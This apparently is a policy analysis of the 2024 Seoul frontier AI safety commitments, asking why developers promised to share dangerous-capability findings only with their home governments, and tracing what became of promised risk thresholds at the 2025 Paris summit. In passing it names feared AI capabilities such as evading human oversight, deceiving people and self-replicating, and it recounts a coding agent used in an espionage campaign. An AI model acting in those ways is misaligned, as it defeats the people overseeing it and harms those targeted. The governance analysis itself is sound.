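| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 9 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 2 |
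| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | 1 |

The United Kingdom co-hosted the summit and had the best-known AI safety institute, but it was not the home government of any of the sixteen signatories. The closest case was Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The UK government's press release listed that signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", but AGORA's copy of the commitments lists only Google, whose headquarters are in California. The governments of Germany, India and Japan, among others, were also foreign to all the signatories.

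More than half of the signatories, including most of the best-known developers, were American. If all sixteen had interpreted paragraph VII generously and told their home governments everything, the US government would have received reports from nine companies, the French government from one, and the British government from none.

### One crossing, four capitals

Suppose the invented US developer finds in June 2024 that model C crosses the threshold, completing 74 of the 100 virology tasks. It spends the summer building the filter that cuts this number to 12, and releases the model in September with a public report.

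If a model had crossed a risk threshold, Washington would probably have learned first, though not because of the Seoul commitments. Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and it would have required the developer to report its red-team results if the model was above the order's compute threshold. Other agencies might not have received the warning. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the bureau that received the reports was not equipped to share them widely, and nobody had set deadlines for reporting dangerous capabilities. For a model below the compute threshold, the developer could have volunteered the result, but it would have found little guidance and no obvious office to send it to. After Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, Washington would have learned only what the developer thought appropriate to share.

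In the summer of 2024, the British government could learn about a model's risks from its developer or from the American AI safety institute. The developer might let the UK's AI Safety Institute test the model before release, but this was voluntary, and most leading developers had not yet done it, according to a Politico report that spring. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough given these problems with access. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The American institute might share information under a memorandum it had signed with its British counterpart, but in June 2024 it was still unclear what the two could legally share.

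Access might not reveal the crossing either. If the developer supplied model C with its filter on, British testers might see about 12 successes and never learn of the 74. This worry is realistic because *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reports that Google had given the institute only a version of Gemini trained to be harmless, with safety filters running. The UK government's October 2023 guidance had recommended giving outside evaluators versions without these safeguards, since users might get round them and thieves might remove them.

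**Seoul** would most likely have to wait for the public report in September. South Korea was the home government of Naver and Samsung, but a foreign government to this developer. In the UK government's press release, the Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, said he hoped companies would build cooperative networks with "the 'AI Safety Institute' in the future". The developer could have briefed Korean officials, but it had not promised to.

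Chinese officials would read the same report on the same day. They would have even less reason to expect a private briefing, since China had not joined the Bletchley statement under which governments planned to share test results. Like Korean officials, they could test the model after its release if they could get access to it, but only with the filter on.

If the filter fails and no other mitigation makes the residual risk tolerable, a developer that keeps its promise under paragraph IV will not deploy the model, and it may not publish a report either. It owes the public some account of how it carried out paragraph IV, but it could argue that publicizing a dangerous, unreleased model would increase risk. The British, South Korean and Chinese governments might never learn of the model, although a thief who copied the weights could use it against people in any of those countries.

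### The case for a wider reading

A defender of the text can answer that it does not exclude foreign governments. "Including" introduces examples, so "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" leaves room for others. The stated aim is also transparency towards "governments", and paragraph VIII uses the same word without "home". Since the drafters specified "home governments" elsewhere, the broader word should cover foreign governments too.

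This is a convincing reading of what companies may do. A US developer could send its full results to London, Seoul and Beijing on the day its model crossed a risk threshold without violating the commitments, although the law might restrict what it could send. But the commitments don't require this, because even if a foreign government is a trusted actor, a company can follow the recommendation by telling only its home government. The aim doesn't change this, because it is only for companies to be "appropriately" transparent.

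The better argument is that publication reaches every state at once, and no company has to decide whether to trust the reader. In the UK government's press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to "support informed policy making around the world". That expectation is reasonable for thresholds and general procedures.

Full public disclosure is less reasonable when a test finds dangerous capabilities. A developer can safely announce that its model failed every virology task. If the model completed 74 of them, attackers could learn from a full report what the model could help with, and thieves could learn whose weights to steal. The UK government had warned in its guidance that such information could motivate or help others to acquire the same capabilities. The exception for disclosures that would increase risk therefore applies most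 strongly to the most dangerous models. The exception for commercial secrets should weaken as the danger grows, because the public then benefits more from a warning, but the company judges that benefit itself.

In most cases, neither exception justifies complete silence. They apply only "insofar as" publication would do harm, and a company can often publish part of what it knows. On security, Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its protection is sufficient and tell its home government which of five standard levels it has reached. Similarly, the invented developer could announce that model C had crossed its biological threshold and that the company had added safeguards. The announcement would reveal little, and every government could read it.

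A foreign health ministry would still not know which pathogens the tests covered or which steps the model could help with, and it would need those details to decide what to prepare for. The developer would have good reason to keep them out of a public report. It could send them privately, but the only government paragraph VII names as a recipient is the developer's own.

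## Why no duty to inform foreign governments was written

No negotiator, minister or company seems to have publicly explained why the Seoul commitments name only a company's home government. The UK government's press release quotes 25 people, including ministers from both host countries and representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories. None mentions warning a foreign government about a dangerous model. Yi Zeng came closest, saying that companies and countries should share their experience assessing risks so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes.

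It isn't clear who wrote the clause. Lee, the Korean minister, said that the companies had "established" the commitments in collaboration with the two host governments, while according to the British release, the governments "secured" them. Any explanation of the omission is therefore an inference from the wording, the summit's other texts, and what the same governments and companies did before and afterwards.

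### What the governments signed in Seoul

Two of the texts that governments adopted in Seoul describe what they might share with each other. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a plan for their AI safety institutes to cooperate. The plan appears in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the broader Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley statement on testing six months earlier.

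The leaders listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate", and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. This is the closest either text comes to asking governments to warn each other. If a US developer's model completed 74 of 100 virology tasks, as model C did in the invented example, that result would be the kind of information described. But the leaders expressed only an intention to take steps, and they left open whether sharing information would be one of them. They named no event that would require one government to contact another.

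At the AI Seoul Summit the next day, ministers from 27 states and an EU representative agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", and their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed there. Each government would thus oversee the developers on its own territory.

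The ministers planned to share "best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" between countries, and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. Evaluation datasets are collections of test tasks, so Japanese officials who had the American virology tasks and access to the model could run the same test themselves. They could not learn from the tasks alone how any American model had scored.

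| Text | Governments taking part | What they planned to exchange | Original Seoul signatories whose home government took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU | Outcomes of evaluations, with countries where the model will be deployed | 13 of 16 |
| Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same ten and the EU | Possibly, information on models' capabilities, limitations and risks | 13 of 16 |
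| Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Best practices and evaluation datasets | 15 of 16 |

The largest group of governments planned to exchange the least sensitive information. The United Arab Emirates, home of two signatory companies, joined only the Ministerial Statement. China, home of Zhipu.ai, joined none of the three. Chinese officials did attend in person and take part in the discussions, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from the summit's last day.

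### A task for governments

The explanation best supported by the documents is that companies signed one text and governments signed others, and that warning a foreign state is a job for governments. Governments had taken on this role at Bletchley, where they planned to share test outcomes.

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described a similar division in the closing release from Seoul. Companies would set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". She was talking about who sets thresholds, not who receives a warning.

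People who want much firmer reporting requirements have also tended to want the reports sent to a single authority. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, if necessary over a day-and-night emergency phone line. The agency would then coordinate efforts to contain it.

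If the drafters in Seoul had this division in mind, they were relying on developers to tell their home governments and on those governments to tell others. Both steps were optional. For the two Emirati companies and Zhipu.ai, there was not even a plan for the second step, because their governments had not joined the Bletchley testing statement.

The division of roles also does not explain why companies could not make their own promise. A year earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the British prime minister early access to their models, so they were able to deal directly with a foreign government when they chose to.

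### Secrecy and rivalry

Companies had commercial reasons to keep the list of recipients short. Developers had been unwilling to give British officials their model weights because they worried that other governments would make similar requests. The same worry could apply to warnings, although a test result is much less sensitive. A company that had agreed to alert the British government might have found it awkward to refuse the Saudi or Chinese government.

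British officials also had a reason not to insist on a duty to inform foreign governments. TIME reports that they left the 2023 talks believing it was far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk losing access to their models. There is no evidence that either side raised these concerns when discussing the Seoul clause.

The number of governments to notify could have been an objection in itself. In 2026 CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic policy, warned that companies might face a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes if every government developed its own standards. Having to notify dozens of governments could create a similar burden, especially if each one asked for the information in a different form. A single shared contact point, which the nuclear convention already uses, would avoid most of that burden.

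Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. *The Closing Window* recommends that they track AI progress at home and abroad, partly to learn when rivals may be approaching dangerous capabilities. A government that follows this advice has more interest in receiving foreign warnings than in sending its own. If the US government told the Chinese government that an American model could break into well-defended networks, it would also reveal how far American AI had advanced. This is a good explanation for leaving rivals off the list, but not for leaving off allies. The drafters could have named the governments that joined the Statement of Intent, which were already considering exchanging such information.

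Export rules look like another obstacle, but neither the companies' commitments nor the two government statements mention them. The best-documented case came two years later. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive from the US Department of Commerce that required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

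That directive cannot explain a choice made in May 2024. It also restricted access to the models, but a government can act on a warning without access to the model. If the drafters were worried about export law, they could have added "where the law permits".

### The lack of a common threshold

A duty to report needs a trigger, and in May 2024 governments had not agreed on a level of capability or risk that would serve as one. The ministers only hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a policy meeting whose participants were still looking for diplomatic routes to "measurable and enforceable red line thresholds".

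But companies could have promised to notify foreign governments without a common threshold. Under paragraph IV, a company's own threshold can already oblige it to stop development, and the same event could have triggered a duty to give notice. The companies accepted the obligation to stop, even though stopping is far more expensive than writing to a few governments.

The warnings would have been uneven. In the invented example, a developer with a threshold of 70 would have had to report model C, while one with a threshold of 80 would not. The most cautious companies would have sent the most warnings, and every company would have had one more reason to set its thresholds high. Foreign officials might also have struggled to compare warnings from different companies. But companies made the promise to halt even though it has two of the same drawbacks: it falls most heavily on the cautious and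 gives companies a reason to set high thresholds.

### Reliance on safety institutes

Officials may also have expected experts to share test results informally. The UK's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, a month before the summit, and by November the two had carried out several joint testing exercises. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced institutes, and counts the agreement that the institutes would work as a network among the summit's substantive outcomes. An official who expected that network to grow could reasonably have thought a formal duty would add little.

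The network then ran into political trouble. According to Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 and narrowed their work to security risks. They also suggested renaming the network, but its members rejected the idea. The United States stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises. However, the head of South Korea's institute said in an interview reported by Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that collaboration within the ten-member network remained strong despite the changes in US policy.

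Events in 2026 support both accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July and published the results a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Cooperation between institutes could therefore produce a useful warning quickly, at least about a model already released to the public.

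The developer of a restricted model decides who may test it. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. Every other foreign government had to wait for what the institute, Anthropic or the US government chose to share.

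### American, Chinese and Gulf companies under one text

The hosts were proud of how many regions the signatories came from. Sunak called it a "world first" for leading companies from so many parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and the UK government's release repeatedly mentions the Chinese and Emirati signatories. Keeping China involved also mattered to people around the summits. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists senior American and Chinese engagement as one of three outcomes on which the following summit's success depended.

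China's involvement was limited from the start. Digital Watch's *Agreement on testing new AI models between developers and governments* reported at the time that China had stayed out of the Bletchley testing agreement. CSIS notes that the organisers of both summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it had no part in the leaders' session that produced the Statement of Intent.

A duty to inform all affected governments would have required American developers to tell Beijing about models that could help with cyberattacks, and Zhipu.ai to tell Washington about its own. The drafters could have limited the list to friendly states, but that would have meant asking a Chinese company to sign a text that excluded its own government. The term "home government" avoids both problems, because every signatory could accept it and none had to report to a rival of its own state.

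This explanation fits the wording better than the others, and it would also account for the pattern in the table, where the information exchanged becomes less sensitive as the group of governments grows. It is still an inference. Its weakest point is that the drafters attached "as appropriate" to most of the difficult promises, and a reference to "other affected governments, as appropriate" would not have forced any company to tell a rival anything.

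Perhaps nobody proposed a duty to inform foreign governments, though the British government had at least considered warnings to governments in its October 2023 guidance. Finding out whether someone raised that idea at the Seoul talks and someone else removed it would require seeing the drafts or asking the people who negotiated them.

### The argument for a duty

A practical reason for a duty to inform foreign governments is that a model developed in one country can do harm in many others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even states with strong rules remain exposed, because data, infrastructure and supply chains cross borders. Countries with weak oversight may unintentionally become sources of harm to others, and governments differ greatly in their ability to audit AI systems.

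An espionage campaign that Anthropic, an American company, disclosed in November 2025 shows how this can happen. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers got into a small number of the targets.

An earlier warning might have helped potential victims. Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-run campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A cyber agency that knew in advance that a model could run such attacks would have had good reason to get those weaknesses fixed first. But the model may not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds before the campaign, so a duty tied to thresholds might not have produced the warning.

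Some lawyers go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, build the argument in several steps:

1. Under human rights law, states must do more than refrain from killing. The right to life also gives them a positive obligation to protect people from threats.
2. Under the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm may be serious and irreversible. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law.
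3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally accept that the risk is above zero.
4. States therefore have to regulate AI development now, and the obligation covers a threat that crosses borders.

Druzin and colleagues set out to establish a duty to regulate, which a state might fulfil without telling other governments anything. A duty to notify would need a further, plausible step: that a state which must protect people abroad from dangerous activity on its territory also owes their governments a warning when it learns of the danger, so that they can take precautions.

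Several steps in this argument are open to dispute. It concerns human extinction and may not apply to a model that makes a limited biological attack somewhat easier. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal limits of the precautionary principle are still debated. A state could also accept the obligation but claim to have already met it through domestic testing.

A more basic objection is that obligations of this kind bind states, not companies. If an American developer told nobody about model C, at most the United States, not the developer, would have broken international law, by failing to require a report or to pass on what it knew. The legal argument therefore cannot show that the Seoul companies left out something they were legally obliged to do. It does support criticism of the governments that wrote the two statements, because they could have agreed to warn each other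 and to require the necessary reports from their own developers.

### What notice between states would require

States have accepted such a duty before. The nuclear notification convention came into force one month after its adoption, and it now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. But governments negotiated it in the months after Chernobyl, when many of them had just seen the harm a late warning could cause.

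For AI, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have worked out when one country's incident should go to others. Officials would take each incident through eight criteria in order. They would first check that AI was a cause and that the case was not excluded, as a military one might be. They would then ask whether it belonged to a short list of events that need immediate international escalation even if nobody has yet been hurt:

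- a model has given help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- someone has taken a model's weights
- the developer has lost control of the model

This list is modelled on the International Health Regulations, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox. For all other incidents, officials would consider related cases, the severity of the harm, whether it could spread across borders and whether it was irreversible. Near misses could lead to a lower-level alert.

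Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, including some variants they constructed. Five led to international escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI triggered immediate escalation. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not even lead to an alert, which suggests the criteria might miss some early signs of the biological and chemical dangers that companies worry about most.

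The scheme leaves a larger gap for the Seoul commitments because it covers only incidents that developers observe once people are using a model. Model C scored 74 out of 100 in a test before release, so that result would not count. Gomez and colleagues would justify escalation before any harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. A model locked inside its developer's own systems would probably fail the second condition, but it could meet all three if thieves copied its weights.

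For the scheme to cover threshold crossings, governments would have to add dangerous test results to the list for immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues found that triggers work only if they rest on shared definitions and somebody has the data to apply them. The Seoul commitments did not secure either condition, because each company defined its own thresholds and could keep its test results private. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe what at each stage of an incident before deciding when to escalate it. Only the developer sees the result of a threshold test at first, so a warning between governments would have to begin with a compulsory report from the developer to its own government.

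Many countries could not yet require such a report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that a duty to report incidents cannot be enforced unless it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if it is not made. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, although EU law supplied one in two of them, France and Germany. The Seoul text specifies no trigger, no deadline and no consequence for failing to report.

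A treaty with a numerical threshold would avoid arguments over whether a test result is dangerous enough to report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. International authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and larger runs would be illegal. The authorities would therefore know about a model before it was trained, regardless of its eventual capabilities.

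This agreement goes far beyond notification, since it would stop companies from training more capable models. It also includes inspections and the tracking of AI chips, because the parties would not take each other's word. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. A duty only to send warnings would require much less of governments, but the United States and China would still have to be willing to tell each other about their most dangerous models.

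## Paris, February 2025: what became of the thresholds

France and India chaired the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then, and governments had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds.

### Two tasks with one deadline

The companies' task, publishing a framework, was easy to check. The governments' task, set out in paragraph W3 of the ministerial statement adopted at the AI Seoul Summit, was vaguer. Ministers from 27 states and an EU representative planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

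Elsewhere in the statement they named two kinds of capability that worried them:

- meaningful help to non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons
- evasion of human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or replicating without permission

An ambition to develop proposals is far short of an agreed threshold, because somebody would still have had to write a proposal and governments would have had to consider and adopt it. The UK government went further in its closing press release from Seoul, describing the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

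Suppose the ministers had agreed that completing 70 of the 100 virology tasks in the invented example marked a severe risk. A developer that had set its own threshold at 80 could still have released model C, which scored 74, but it would have had to explain why it disagreed with 27 governments. Those governments could later have made a score of 70 trigger a duty to give notice, though W3 doesn't mention such a duty.

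### Which companies published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Several others published theirs shortly before the deadline. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praised new commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked what had happened to Mistral, the host country's signatory.

After the deadline, the Midas Project, a campaign group, checked whether the original sixteen companies had met the commitments. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group's tracker listed six companies as having fully met them, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. In a press release on 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) wrote that most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitments. Meta and xAI had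 published documents, but the group also judged their substance, and xAI's was only a draft.

Four more companies signed later: 01.AI and MiniMax of China, and Magic and NVIDIA of the United States. The UK government added new signatories to its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows which of the twenty signatories have published a framework.

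| Home government | Published a framework | No framework for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

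In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. This is consistent with *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, have failed to publish one. METR names only six companies as having published nothing of the kind because it lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models.

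The paper on China appeared at a conference in June 2026, but its count is also twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. One of the eight may have published a framework since then, though no later list seems to include it.

Some of the eight companies without a framework may have no models advanced enough to count as frontier AI. That is a weak excuse, though, because they chose to sign commitments about frontier models and accepted a deadline.

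Although the Chinese signatories were silent, Chinese developers had made some safety promises. According to the paper on China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The red lines were a Chinese version of an intolerable-risk threshold, but they didn't come from a company that had signed the Seoul commitments.

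Nine of the eleven American signatories have published plans for handling severe risks, compared with three of the other nine, none of them Chinese. Officials in London or Seoul can therefore read what most American signatories say they will do, but officials in Washington have no such plan to read from any Chinese signatory.

Publishing a framework is also only a first step. In its 2025 survey of companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offered separate answers for a framework still being put into practice and one "substantially implemented" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Mistral came last in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but xAI, which had published a framework, also received a failing grade.

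### No joint proposal from governments

No government seems to have formally proposed shared thresholds before or at the Paris summit. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but the final statement included no such proposal.

Other bodies tried to fill the gap. Raman and colleagues, writing in the month of the summit, list efforts by the OECD and the Safe AI Forum to gather ideas about thresholds and early warnings. They also cite a January 2025 consultation report by the Future Society, a think tank, and its partners. The report called on the summit's participants and the network of AI safety institutes to supplement the companies' promises with concrete thresholds. This appeal, made weeks before the deadline, suggests that governments had not shown outsiders any proposal of their own.

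Some governments were addressing unacceptable risk separately, each for its own jurisdiction. In October 2024 the Biden administration told US federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications. In December the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because they could not adequately mitigate its risks.

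Political changes probably contributed. Britain and South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit. By the time of the Paris summit, Britain had a new government, and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had declared martial law in December 2024 and then faced impeachment. Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. The officials with the most reason to pursue W3 were working for new leaders or dealing with a crisis, and France, the new host, had other priorities.

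### What it means to "note" a commitment

The AI Action Summit (2025) ended with a six-paragraph statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement mentions the Seoul commitments once, in a sentence where the signatories "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

The change of verb matters because, in diplomatic texts, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, describes both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". That decision does not bind a summit outside the UN, but the same foreign ministries work on UN and summit texts and know the convention. The governments in Paris praised the earlier meetings and took no position on what the companies had promised there.

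The Paris statement contains no threshold, no plan to check the companies' frameworks and no rule about telling anyone when a threshold is crossed. It doesn't mention W3, chemical or biological weapons, or AI that evades human oversight. Its paragraph on trust and safety names only risks to "information integrity". The signatories promise to "continue the work on AI transparency" but don't say who should disclose anything. Even without settling a threshold, the governments could have welcomed the Seoul commitments, urged the companies with overdue frameworks to publish them, or agreed to review progress at the next summit.

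These omissions predate any last-minute bargaining in Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft circulated to delegations on 7 February, already has the same sentence noting the commitments. The main change before adoption was to one sentence about existing work on AI governance. Any push to include thresholds had failed by the time the draft circulated.

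Of the 27 states whose ministers had announced the ambition in W3, 21 signed the Paris statement, as did the EU. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States are not listed as signatories. The statement didn't report on the ambition, postpone it or formally drop it.

### France's wider agenda

The French government had never put thresholds at the centre of its plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, pointed to an influential report by France's official AI commission, whose leader was also organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that talk of them helped to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI development in already dominant, mostly American companies. France was trying to build up its own developers, so it had reason to be wary of strict rules for frontier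 models, and the Paris statement lists "avoiding market concentration" among its aims.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, organised the summit. Under her, safety became part of one of five themes; the other four were work, culture and innovation, public-interest AI, and global governance. She thought companies had already made plenty of commitments, and wanted to make those compatible with each other and with existing rules. Before the summit, she said there was no evidence at that time of a risk that AI could escape human control, one of the two concerns that ministers had named in Seoul. Shortly after the summit, however, Bouverot (2025) listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises.

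The programme followed these priorities. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the organisers left no place in the programme for companies to follow up on the frameworks they had promised. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that none of the signatories presented its framework at the event, where they talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Some companies and researchers did present frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

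This weakened the publication deadline. Companies without thresholds would have been embarrassed if each company had been required to explain its thresholds to ministers at the summit. In Paris, companies faced no official questions if they had missed the deadline and got no official credit if they had met it.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The two governments stayed out for different reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Writing to a member of the House of Lords in July 2025, the minister Twycross (2025) gave much the same explanation and added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

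Many people doubted that this was the whole story. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) mentions speculation that Britain wanted to side with Washington. Downing Street denied it: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

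The complaint about national security fits the text. A footnote in the February draft limits the draft to civil uses of AI, and the final version does not mention weapons. But the British government did not publicly mention thresholds when it explained its refusal, although Britain had co-hosted the summit that produced W3. It also does not seem to have offered a proposal of its own, and its demand for more substance would have been more convincing if it had included a draft threshold.

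The United States gave no formal reasons, the Law Gazette noted. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). According to CSIS, US officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

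Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that the US had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but covers the environment and the UN at some length. If the report is right, the drafters met one of the three American conditions, the one closest to the subject of W3. That doesn't prove that American pressure removed the thresholds, since the French organisers had little interest in them either.

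The US refusal to sign left a large gap in any future arrangement, because eleven of the twenty signatory companies are American. The United States would not sign a text that merely noted their commitments, and Vance's speech gave foreign governments little reason to expect that the United States would soon require those companies to warn them.

China signed in Paris, which surprised some observers. It had not joined the Seoul ministerial statement, so its signature broadened participation. But the Chinese government accepted no obligation about frontier models by signing, and the word "note" in the text does not amount to approval of the commitments. The text was easier for Beijing to accept partly because it required so little.

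### Wider participation or abandoned work

Defenders of the summit regard the change of focus as an achievement. An article published by eTrade for all accepts that the missing American and British signatures could count as a diplomatic failure, but calls the summit a success that clarified the debate and shifted it from AI safety towards innovation and the public good. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, while Bletchley Park had room for about 100 people. Many of the countries represented in Paris have no frontier developer and had little say at the earlier meetings. Access to AI, jobs and energy use are current concerns for them, whereas an engineered pandemic is still only a possibility.

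CSIS calls the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the series, comparing its roughly sixty signatories with 29 at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The Seoul figure covers only the leaders' text; the ministerial statement had 28 signatories, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, and they still named specific dangers and set themselves a deadline. A larger group does make consensus harder, as CSIS points out, but the organisers could have asked the governments behind W3 to report separately while everyone else discussed jobs and energy.

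Critics were angrier about what the summit statement left out than about what it added. Before the summit, the newsletter Transformer leaked a draft, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises about thresholds and evaluations but "ignored them entirely". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

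"Entirely" goes too far for the companies, since the deadline led several to publish frameworks. Scientists also finished the first full International AI Safety Report in time, as the ministers had hoped, although the organisers gave it only a side event. The criticism is fair for the governments' own work on thresholds. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, later described Paris as part of a broader shift away from a focus on risk, which the G7's leaders joined by narrowing their earlier emphasis on global AI dangers.

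Wider participation should have strengthened the case for cross-border disclosure. Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, but only five were home to a company that had made the Seoul commitments. The other 53 could learn that a threshold had been crossed only from a foreign company or government, and the statement did not make either more likely to tell them.

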